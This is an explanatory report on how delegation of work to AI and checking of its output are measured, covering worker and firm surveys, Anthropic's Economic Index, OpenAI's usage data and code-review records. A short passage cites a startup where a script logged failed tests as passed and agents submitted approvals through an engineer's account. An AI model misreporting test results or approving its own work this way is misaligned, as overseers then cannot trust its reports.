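# How much work is delegated to AI and how much of it is checked: the existing data

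## What delegating work to AI and checking it mean, and how each is measured

People delegate work to AI when they have a system such as ChatGPT or Claude produce text, code or images from written instructions. For example, an office worker might have it draft a letter, or a programmer might have it write a whole feature. Someone may then check the result by reading it closely or trying it out, or may pass it on as it is. The two quantities to measure are how much work people delegate and how much of the results anyone checks.

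Researchers know far more about how much work people delegate to AI than about how much of it they check. AI companies keep logs of what users ask for, and statistical offices and pollsters ask people and firms whether they use AI. Checking mostly happens after the text has left the chat window, so the logs don't record it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed the US public for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found little earlier research on how people check AI output in everyday settings. The existing figures are easy to misread because a few everyday words are used for quite different acts.

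### Adoption and delegation

Adoption means whether a person or firm uses AI at all, or how often. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a week and a lawyer who has it draft every contract are both adopters, so an adoption rate doesn't measure how much work AI does.

Delegation means handing AI all or part of a piece of work that a person would otherwise have done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a stricter definition, a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation more briefly as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and adds that instructions to AI are often vague, so the user also hands over much of the decision about how to do it. These two definitions suit people who design systems, but they are hard to use for counting delegation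 because a log contains only the request and the answer, not who would take the blame. The first definition is also hard to apply, because a log may not show whether a person would otherwise have done the work. If a shop owner has AI write a newsletter that she would never have written herself, AI hasn't taken over anyone's work, but the newsletter looks like any other delegated writing in a log.

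Delegation also comes in degrees. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over the task, and augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. Asking for a document to be formatted counts as automation, while drafting a marketing strategy over several rounds of comments counts as augmentation. One type of augmentation, called "validation", covers people who ask Claude to check their own work, such as a database query they have written, so a high count of validation would not be evidence that people check the AI's work.

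Those classes fit conversations better than they fit agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) contrasts agents with the simple question-and-answer chatbots of a couple of years earlier. A single instruction to an agent can start a long stretch of work, so the number of instructions may be a poor measure of how much work is delegated. Work can also reach a model without a chat window, through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. An insurer's software might send thousands of incoming claims to a model for summaries without anyone typing a request.

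### Checking, editing and review

Checking is any act meant to find out whether an AI output is right or fit for use. Surveys often call it verification, which some researchers define more narrowly. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, restricts verification to assessing accuracy, credibility and the quality of sources. Ordinary users include more than that. Kelley and colleagues' respondents described searching the web, following links the AI supplied, asking a second AI tool, asking a person who knows the field, and reading for grammar and tone. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of researchers, one respondent described confirming that a passage kept its meaning after AI rewrote it.

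Some people glance at every answer and check only the ones that look suspicious. They could honestly answer either yes or no if asked "do you check?"

Editing means changing an AI output before use. An edit does not prove that someone checked the output, because people also edit for other reasons. Participants in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reworked AI text to hide where it came from and so that they could claim it as their own.

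Review is checking by a defined procedure that leaves a record, such as a partner's sign-off in an accounting firm. In software, the record is usually in a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can discuss, review, and either reject or merge, meaning add to the project. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps each pull request's comments and reviews separate from its automated test results, according to its *Pull requests* guide. Outsiders can still count these entries years later in public projects, which is why so much of the data on checking concerns code.

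Such records provide two measures of review. Review coverage is the share of outputs with at least one recorded review, and it means little unless we also know whether the reviewer was human. Review depth is how closely a reviewer looked, which researchers usually infer from comments, change requests or time. In self-review, the only person who reviews an agent's pull request is the developer who set the agent to work. Researchers can reasonably count that developer as either a reviewer or the author. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that this choice alone determined whether agents' code appeared to get more or less independent review than human code.

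### Four hard cases

Measures that rely on edits miss any check that leads to no changes, such as when a manager has AI translate a contract, reads the translation carefully and sends it off unchanged. How good her check was depends on what she compared the translation with. The translation standard ISO 17100:2015, as quoted in EditFast's *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services*, distinguishes a "revision", which compares the translation with the original, from a "review", which examines the translation alone. If she cannot read the original, she can only do a review, in which she will notice a clumsy sentence but may well miss a dropped "not". ISO's *Translation, interpreting and related technology* (2019) notes that translators use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably. Programmers and accountants use "review" differently, to mean a recorded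 procedure.

Suppose someone softens the wording of an email drafted by AI but looks up none of the dates or prices in it. He has edited the draft and, in a limited sense, checked its tone, but he hasn't checked its facts. If asked whether he checked the email, he might say yes in good faith, so the question needs to specify what he checked it for.

The third case is code that passed its automated tests but that no person read. Automated tests are small programs that run the new code and compare what it does with what the programmers expect. Passing them is a check, but a narrow one, because a test catches only the kinds of error its author thought of, and the agent may have written the tests too. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists line-by-line review separately from automated tests, so the code in this case is machine-checked but unreviewed. The record of a passed test can also be wrong.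 *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup where a script logged failed tests as passed.

Last, a company has one AI write a report and a second AI check it. This is checking under the definition above, and many people see it that way. One student in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) treated agreement between different AI answers as a way of checking them. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right if the two systems make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if both learned the same false claim from the same sources. A person who then reads the second AI's findings adds a limited human check because, as Manji points out, that person checks what the AI found and may miss what it missed. If the second AI's review is recorded, review coverage rises even if no person has looked at the work. Reviews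 by agents alone are common enough on GitHub that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts them separately.

### The four kinds of evidence

Usage records, also called telemetry, are an AI company's logs of the prompts, responses and actions in its products. They show directly what users asked for and what the model produced. The type of task and the degree of delegation have to be inferred, often by another AI model that reads and labels the conversations. The records don't show what users later do with an answer outside the product.

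Studies also differ in what they count. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) labels the main output of each conversation. Anthropic has analysed agents that customers run through its API by looking at single actions, such as one command, which it cannot link into longer sequences. It can link a user's requests together in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A percentage of actions is not comparable with a percentage of sessions, even when both come from the same company.

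Surveys record what people say, and researchers have to infer behaviour from those answers. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one group said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, while a separate group, free to choose while doing the tasks, used it on 47%. Because the experiment compares stated preferences with other people's behaviour, it does not prove that workers misreport their own past use, but it is a reason for caution with self-reports.

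Survey results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate the likely size of the sampling error. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. Pollsters can match a panel to the census on age or income, but its members may still use AI more or less than the general population.

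Repository traces record which account proposed each pull request on a site such as GitHub, which account approved it, when, and with what comments. Researchers often have to rely on markers to infer whether an agent wrote the code, and some developers leave these markers out. Researchers also have to infer whether the person who owns the approving account read any of the change. Traces can therefore understate or overstate how much was checked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cautions that a maintainer may study a change and merge it without a comment, and Agarwal and colleagues describe how automated comments can make a pull request look more closely examined than it was.

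Studies of professional practice examine how law firms, accountants, auditors or single companies work. Researchers interview practitioners, read internal policies and files, or follow one team for some weeks. They can learn what a rule requires and how people describe following it, and can sometimes compare that description with documents. A rule that a partner must sign off AI-assisted work does not show that the partner reads it, and one firm's habits may differ from another's. However, such studies can combine sources that are usually separate. Manji, for example, had GitHub's records, transcripts of the agents' sessions and written answers from two engineers. Even together, these sources could not show whether the technical lead or an agent had decided on the approvals that agents submitted through his account.

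### Counting workers or counting outputs

Suppose ten workers produce 100 AI outputs in a week. Two of them use AI heavily and check little, while the other eight use it less and check nearly everything.

| | Workers | Outputs | Share they check | Outputs they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2 | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Other workers | 8 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| All | 10 | 100 | 42% | 42 |

When workers are asked whether they usually check AI outputs, eight of ten say yes, or 80%. When each is asked instead what percentage they check, the answers average 74%. Tracking the outputs would show that the workers checked 42 of 100. All three figures are correct, and every worker answered honestly. The survey figures differ from the output count because the surveys give each worker equal weight, while two people produced most of the outputs.

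Real questionnaires often measure checking per person. *Kolab* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, includes the statement "I rarely use AI output without checking it". Agreement describes a person's habit, so estimating the share of outputs checked would require knowing how much each respondent produces. The survey could also understate checking, if the heavy users were the careful ones. Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI. This hints at the pattern in the table, though a few remarks cannot establish how common it is. Counting outputs has its own weakness, because it gives a summary of a routine meeting the same weight as a tax return.

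So a figure on delegation or checking needs three questions put to it.

- **Share of what?** The base may be workers, firms, conversations, hours or pull requests. An agent session that produces forty files can count as one output or as forty.
- **Observed by whom?** An AI company sees its own products, a worker sees her own screen, and a firm knows about the tools it has introduced. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared reports from European workers and firms and found groups where firms reported much AI use and workers little, probably because the AI ran in background systems. In a smaller number workers reported more than the firms' answers would suggest, which fits staff using tools on their own initiative.
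- **Checked how?** A person, a test or another AI may have done it, for facts or only for tone, and with or without the original at hand. A tick beside "I usually verify" settles none of this.

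## How much work people say they hand to AI

Most surveys about AI at work measure only adoption. A few also cover particular tasks, and one US survey from July 2026 measures how much of each task AI does and how much workers change its output.

### Workers who use AI

In August 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the polling company Gallup's page of results from its probability-based panel. The corresponding figures were 50%, 28% and 13% in February 2026, when Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), and 45%, 23% and 10% in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*).

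The 53% includes both daily and occasional users. Over the year to August 2026 it rose by less than a fifth, while daily use rose by more than half. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed people in Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026 and found that growth after 2024 came mostly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, and much less from new users. So adoption could level off while people keep giving AI more to do. Frequency is only a rough measure of how much work people give AI, since a worker who has it tidy one email every morning is a daily user.

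The wording of the question also affects the result. Between July 30 and August 4, 2025, the pollster Verasight gave 971 Americans a list of tasks, such as writing emails or doing research, and 60% said they used AI for at least one task at work (*Four in ten Americans say they don't use AI at work*). Gallup's figure from the same month was 45%. A list probably reminds people of small uses that they forget when asked a general question. Gallup's total also excludes anyone who uses AI less than a few times a year, while such a person could still tick a task on Verasight's list. The samples differed too, so wording may not explain the whole 15-point gap.

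### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% said yes (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. It was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail.

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes that increase to the new wording rather than to new users. Charts that plot the old and new figures as one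 series therefore make adoption appear to surge in November 2025.

Wording also distorts comparisons with Europe. Worker surveys find more AI use in the US than in Europe, yet firm surveys seemed to find the opposite. The main European firm survey, which Eurostat coordinates across 32 countries, lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed economists found that European firms were on average five times as likely to report using AI for any purpose as for production. From this, they projected that 34% of US firms would have reported using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau asked its new question months later, only half that share reported using AI. The economists suggest that a list of eight technologies draws more yes answers than one general question. The European survey covers whether firms use AI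 and for what, but has no equivalent to the US data on how much of a task AI does.

Even a well-worded firm survey gives a five-person shop the same weight as a company with 50,000 staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%.

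Gallup reports that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but a few lines later restates this as 49% of US organizations. The share of organizations may be far lower, because thousands of employees can be describing the same large company.

The Census researchers also asked firms about AI use in their workers' tasks, which is closer to measuring delegation. They found workers using AI for tasks in 23% of firms, including some that had not formally adopted it. Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to augment tasks. However, that answer describes the firm as a whole and doesn't show how much of any task AI did.

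### From using AI to handing it tasks

Researchers can measure delegation more closely by asking workers about individual tasks, but no one will sit through a list of thousands. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) first asked each worker's occupation and then showed the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, and then the ones they used AI to help with.

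The researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column about the study, reports that for more than 40% of tasks, at least 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it. The share reaches half for less than 3% of tasks. Bick and colleagues conclude that people doing very similar work differ a good deal in whether they use AI. Their question does not measure how much of each task AI does.

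Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked the missing question in a survey it ran with the polling company Ipsos from July 10 to 19, 2026. Ipsos (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 1,747 adults, of whom 1,106 were employed, and removed three for poor-quality answers. Of the remaining 1,103, 469 had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days, according to Epoch AI (2026). The margin of error is 3 points for the whole sample and wider for smaller groups, such as these 469 AI users or the people who do one particular task.

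Epoch AI chose ten tasks from O*NET to represent common knowledge work. For each one, it asked workers:

- whether they use AI for it;
- how much of it AI performs;
- whether AI now handles work that they or their team used to pass to someone else;
- whether the task takes less time than before;
- how much they edit what AI produces.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives the share of workers who use AI for a task, among those who do that task. The share ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. It was 46% for analyzing data and 39% for reading work documents.

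Far fewer people hand over a whole task. AI did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of those who design systems or software, and for less than 7% on every other task. Most workers who use AI, even in software design, still do a substantial part of the task themselves, but the survey can't show whether that is the hard part. A programmer who writes the specification and leaves all the code to AI might say that AI does "most" of the task or only "part" of it.

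Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. Epoch AI points out that handing over more work may not have caused the difference, since people may hand over more when they are already trying to save time or when the task is one AI handles well. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, and that share was similar however much of the work AI did.

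### The one-in-five figure

In the survey, 20% of respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Respondents named data analysis most often (7.1%), followed by reading documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

This is direct evidence that AI has taken over work from other people. But it is too narrow to measure delegation in general, because it leaves out everything workers used to do themselves. A solicitor who once wrote her own letters and now has AI write them all would answer no, even though she has delegated a great deal. The answers can also overstate delegation, because one small task is enough for a yes, and five members of a team could each report the same lost contractor. Epoch AI warns that a shift in tasks doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a job.

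Two figures for data analysis seem to contradict each other, probably because the questions cover different amounts of work. Less than 7% of the people who analyze data said AI does most or all of it, yet 7.1% of *all* respondents, including those who never analyze data, said AI had taken over data analysis they used to pass on. For example, a sales manager who used to have an analyst make one monthly table might now have AI make it, while still doing most of her other analysis herself. She could accurately say both that AI does all of the work she once passed on and that it does only part of her data analysis.

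### What workers do with the output

Workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including 6% with no changes. They revised another 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

Epoch AI calls these figures shares of outputs, but workers gave one answer per task, however many pieces of text or code AI produced for it. The true share of outputs used almost unedited is therefore higher than 66% if heavy users edit less than light users, and lower if they edit more.

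Epoch AI describes workers as "accepting" these outputs, but the 66% doesn't measure how much AI work goes unchecked. People can check an output and leave it unchanged, or edit it without checking its facts.

If workers changed at least a word in nearly all of the AI output, they at least opened nearly all of it. But a minor edit may take only a few seconds, so the editing figures are consistent with workers checking almost everything or almost nothing of substance.

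Checking is not among the five subjects that Epoch AI lists for each task. A question such as "before you used the output, did you check whether its facts were right?" would have let researchers compare checking and editing for the same task. Other pollsters have asked workers directly about checking, but not alongside these measures of how much AI did. Epoch AI cautions against treating the editing result as a measure of quality, and found no consistent link between how much workers edited and whether they saved time.

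### Why the percentages cannot be combined

| Figure | Share of whom or what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year |
| 19.8% | Firms | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| 25–57% | Workers who do a given task | Any use of AI for that task |
| 10% at most | Workers who do a given task | AI doing all or nearly all of it |
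| 20% | Employed adults | AI taking over at least one task once passed to another person |
| 66% | AI-assisted tasks | Using the output unchanged or with minor edits |

The sales manager with the monthly table could appear in five of these six rows, and her employer in the other, so adding any of the figures together could count her more than once. We also can't multiply them to estimate what share of all work AI does. For that, we would need to know how many hours people spend on each task and what fraction of that work AI now does. "Part" and "most or all" are too vague to give that fraction, and ten tasks chosen to represent knowledge work leave out most of what a plumber or a waiter does.

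Comparing two figures can be just as misleading, even when the same organisation produced both. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey with Ipsos in which 27% of one group of workers said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks. July's 20% is not evidence of a fall, because the March figure covers only employed people who had used AI in the past week and used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. About half of adults had used AI that week, and about half of the employed users met the second condition. If employed people used AI about as much as adults in general, the 27% comes to roughly 7% of all employed adults. The questions also differed, because in March the replaced task could be one that workers used to do themselves.

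In October 2026, Epoch AI began a monthly survey that repeats the same core questions, which should make real changes easier to see. Several questions differ from those asked in March and July, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), so comparisons with the earlier results still need care.

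## What chat and API records show about delegation

AI companies can count requests in their own records instead of asking workers what they delegate. Anthropic publishes such counts for Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index, and OpenAI publishes them for ChatGPT in OpenAI Signals.

According to the Index, users handed the task over to Claude in 41% of chat conversations in January 2025, 49% in August 2025 and 44% in February 2026. Changes in method and in who uses Claude could explain much of this variation. Users delegate more in API traffic and in Claude Code than in chat, so the chat figures are a poor guide to the total.

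### How Anthropic makes the Index

Anthropic's researchers count conversations using a tool called Clio. Claude models read and label each conversation, and the researchers see only the totals. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first edition of the Index, describes the steps.

1. **Sampling.** The researchers drew a million conversations from one week in December 2024. All came from the Free and Pro plans, so the sample contains no business accounts.
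2. **Screening.** A small Claude model answered yes or no to the question of whether a conversation possibly involved an occupational task.
3. **Matching.** Claude matched each remaining conversation to a task in O*NET, the US jobs database that Bick and colleagues also used. The list of nearly 20,000 tasks is too long to fit in a prompt, so the researchers first had Claude sort it into 12 broad groups and 474 narrower ones. Claude then picked a broad group, a narrower group inside it, and finally a single task.
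4. **Labelling.** Claude chose which of five patterns best described how the user worked with it, or "None" if the conversation gave too little to go on.
5. **Adding up.** The researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts, to protect individual users' privacy.

A user whose conversation matches an occupation's task doesn't necessarily have that occupation. When someone plans their own meals with Claude, for example, the conversation counts as dietitians' work. In November 2025, 46% of conversations in Claude's chat app were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were coursework, according to the Index's January edition (Anthropic, 2026). The Index's percentages for chat therefore cover personal use and coursework as well as work.

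To test the labels, people read a few conversations that they could access because users had sent them to Anthropic as feedback, so the sample may not be typical. The readers agreed with Claude's choice of pattern in 90.7% of 150 conversations, and found its choice of O*NET task acceptable in 86% of another 150. An error rate of about 9% in the pattern labels has little effect on the totals if the mistakes cancel out, but could move them by several points if most of the mistakes are in the same direction.

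In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with data that the product records automatically. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code, the recorded data showed code changes. This suggests that simple labels are fairly reliable, but no automatic record shows whether a user handed over a task or collaborated on it.

### The five patterns

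| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks for a French translation of a paragraph and takes the answer |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user pastes in the error message from a script, tries Claude's fix, and pastes in the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user asks for a cover letter and then for several rounds of changes |
| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
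| Validation | Augmentation | A user has translated a letter and asks Claude whether the translation is right |

The validation pattern covers only people's checks of their own work. The original paper's instruction to the labelling model defines validation as "Human uses AI to check or validate their own work". It was the smallest of the five patterns, and nearly all of it concerned translation. No pattern covers a user doubting an answer and asking Claude to look again, so a conversation where this happens gets the label that best fits the rest of it.

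Whether a conversation is classed as automation or augmentation doesn't reliably show how much the user delegated. In the cover letter example, Claude may write every sentence while the user only asks for changes. The user has delegated the writing, but the conversation counts as augmentation. A question about neural networks also counts as augmentation, although the user may not have handed over any work. A conversation in which a student has Claude solve a geometry problem counts as automation. According to the paper, some conversations that look like automation may be collaboration, since users can rework the answer elsewhere.

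The line between augmentation and automation has also blurred. The 2025 paper classifies a user who asks Claude to add concrete metrics to a draft marketing strategy as iterating on a task, which is augmentation. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic classifies a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it "more casual" as being in a feedback loop, which is automation. These requests are much alike, so if the labelling model treats them differently, small changes in its instructions or judgement could move many conversations from one group to the other.

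### The results from edition to edition

The table gives the main results for the chat app, with API automation in the last column. A dash means the edition's text gives no figure.

| Data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation | API automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
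| February 2026 | – | 44% | 53% | fell sharply |

The first edition reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation. The January 2026 edition restated these as 41% and 56%, probably because its total includes conversations that fit no pattern.

Automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) offered two explanations for the rise in directive use. Better models may get more right on the first attempt, so users need fewer corrections, or users may have grown more confident about handing over whole tasks. Augmentation was ahead again three months later. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, had encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. It also concluded that the August figure had overstated how fast automation was growing.

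Changes in the labelling model may explain part of this rise and fall. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the second edition, Sonnet 4 for August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 for November. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. They still found a significant rise in directive use, and it appeared across many kinds of occupation, so the increase was probably real. Anthropic says the effects of changing the labeller tend to be modest, but the four-point difference in the August data is as large as the whole fall from August to November.

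The people using Claude changed too. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chat conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some students were on winter break during the week of the sample, and many new sign-ups had brought in more casual users. *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an outside summary of that edition, links the new users to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. It is also the source of the 53% and 44% in the table.

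In November, augmentation grew mainly because more users were iterating on tasks. The smaller increase in February came from learning and validation, while simple factual questions, such as those about sports results or the weather, were becoming more common. These questions fit the learning pattern best, even though the people asking them aren't collaborating with Claude. The February increase is therefore weak evidence that people had begun to work more closely with Claude.

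The automation share also varies with users' experience and country. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, and more likely to iterate. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more, and said this result counted against the idea. However, people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before reaching six months, and the earliest users may always have worked differently. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with little Claude use were more likely to delegate whole tasks, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. A surge of sign-ups in those countries could therefore raise the automation share even if existing users kept the same habits.

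Coding has been moving out of the chat app. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in API traffic, which includes Claude Code. A programmer who switches from pasting code into a chat window to giving Claude Code the whole job is delegating more, but no longer appears in the chat figures.

The June 2026 edition makes comparison harder still. Earlier editions each sampled a single week, while this one samples some conversations every day. Daily sampling is an improvement because personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. But the new edition also combines chat with Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, and its main text gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation. It uses the automation share only to compare groups of survey respondents.

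Anthropic says it last updated the Index on June 26, 2026. Its economists have since published studies outside that series. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the company's own staff.

### Delegation through the API

API traffic shows how businesses build Claude into their own software. Automation made up 77% of it in August 2025 and about three-quarters in November. Anthropic found that 64% of API records in November were directive, twice the share in chat. Companies used the API for tasks such as writing sales emails, sorting incoming mail and processing invoices. About 74% of the records were work-related, so the API figures come closer than the chat figures to measuring delegation at work.

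Part of the contrast with chat arises because Anthropic can't link API requests, so each API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. Suppose an employee uses a company's software to revise a contract with Claude over ten rounds. In chat, this would be one conversation and a clear case of task iteration, but through the API it becomes ten records, several of which may look like plain instructions.

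Claude judged that it had succeeded at the task in 49% of API records and 67% of chat conversations. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. The real gap may be smaller, because the single exchange in an API record gives Claude less evidence of how the task turned out.

Anthropic reports that API automation then "decreased sharply" in February 2026. It gives no figure or direct explanation in the main text, but describes a large change in the sample. Claude Code had grown to make up much of the API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

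This could explain the fall without any company delegating less. Anthropic also says that augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so most of the sharp drop in automation must reflect a rise in records that fit neither group. A fragment from the middle of a coding session, such as one command and its result, could easily be one of them. The same edition describes API workflows as far more likely than chat to be directive, and reports that automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months.

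### How much Claude decides

A user can hand over a whole task that leaves Claude almost nothing to decide, such as translating a paragraph, where the original text largely determines the answer. The January 2026 edition therefore added a separate score for autonomy, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), which a Claude model assigns after reading the conversation. In November 2025, automation was far more common in the API than in chat, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

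For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also labelled each conversation's main output. In work conversations in chat and Cowork, this was most often a document or report (20%), followed by an explanation (9%) and an email draft (7%). Claude had the most to decide when producing websites, games and presentations, and the least when producing calculations, translations and short answers. Someone who asks for a website, for example, rarely specifies every colour and menu.

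Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points. About a third of it arose because people make different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they leave more to Claude when making the same things. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

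Anthropic says the requests behind these posts were similar, so the product itself may change how people work. Claude Code sessions used Opus, the more powerful type of model, much more often than chat did, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

The users may also differ. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding tool might keep a file of notes and style rules there, so that one sentence is enough to start a draft, and might later rewrite the post by hand outside the session. The gap of 0.37 points on a five-point scale is modest, and the averages rest on a model's judgement. The count of prompts is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on how "extreme" autonomy is defined.

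In better-paid work, Claude produced more and people also put in more effort. Anthropic sorted work conversations in chat and Cowork by the typical wage for the task. In the top third, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the bottom third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. These figures leave out Claude Code, where a user can start a long piece of work with one prompt.

### ChatGPT messages

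OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts individual messages into three classes by what the user wants. In "asking" messages the user seeks information or clarification, in "doing" messages the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and in "expressing" messages the user shares a view or feeling without wanting either. As with the Index, OpenAI automatically labels the messages and matches them to work activities.

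OpenAI first published results from this method in 2025. In those results, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that about 70% of messages had nothing to do with work.

OpenAI now updates the data regularly, and the October 2026 release covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking was still the largest class. This result compares two settings, so it isn't evidence of the shift over time that the title suggests.

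The 40% for doing is similar to the Index's automation figures, but the two measure different things. If someone asks for a cover letter and then requests six changes, OpenAI would probably count seven doing messages, while Anthropic would count one conversation and label it augmentation. Long exchanges therefore count for more in OpenAI's data, and the doing class includes much of what Anthropic calls task iteration. Asking overlaps with Anthropic's learning pattern, while expressing has no equivalent among Anthropic's five patterns.

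"Doing" is in one respect the better measure of delegation, because it includes drafting whether or not the user later asks for changes. It still counts things that nobody would otherwise have made, such as a cartoon of someone's dog. Messages about images and other media reached 7.8% of all messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

Both sets of ChatGPT figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. They include work done on those accounts but leave out business plans such as ChatGPT Enterprise, education plans, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* that the figures therefore understate use at work.

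## How long agents work alone and how often people step in

After one instruction, an agent may work for a few seconds or for hours. Researchers use the word "autonomy" for how far it goes without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The same model can stop for permission before every command or run all night. The paper describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

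AI companies' records allow three measures of an agent's autonomy: the length of the task a person hands over, the time the agent runs before it stops, and how often a person approves or interrupts what it does. These measures can vary independently. An agent might finish a day's worth of human work in ten minutes, or ask for forty approvals during a job that would take a person five minutes. The autonomy score in Anthropic's Economic Index is different because it measures how much Claude decides.

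### The length of the task

The best data on task length come from OpenAI's Codex, which people use for documents and data analysis as well as code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex with ChatGPT in three groups of users, measuring output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the others include paid contractors.

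| June 2026 | Users active on Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 33% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89% |

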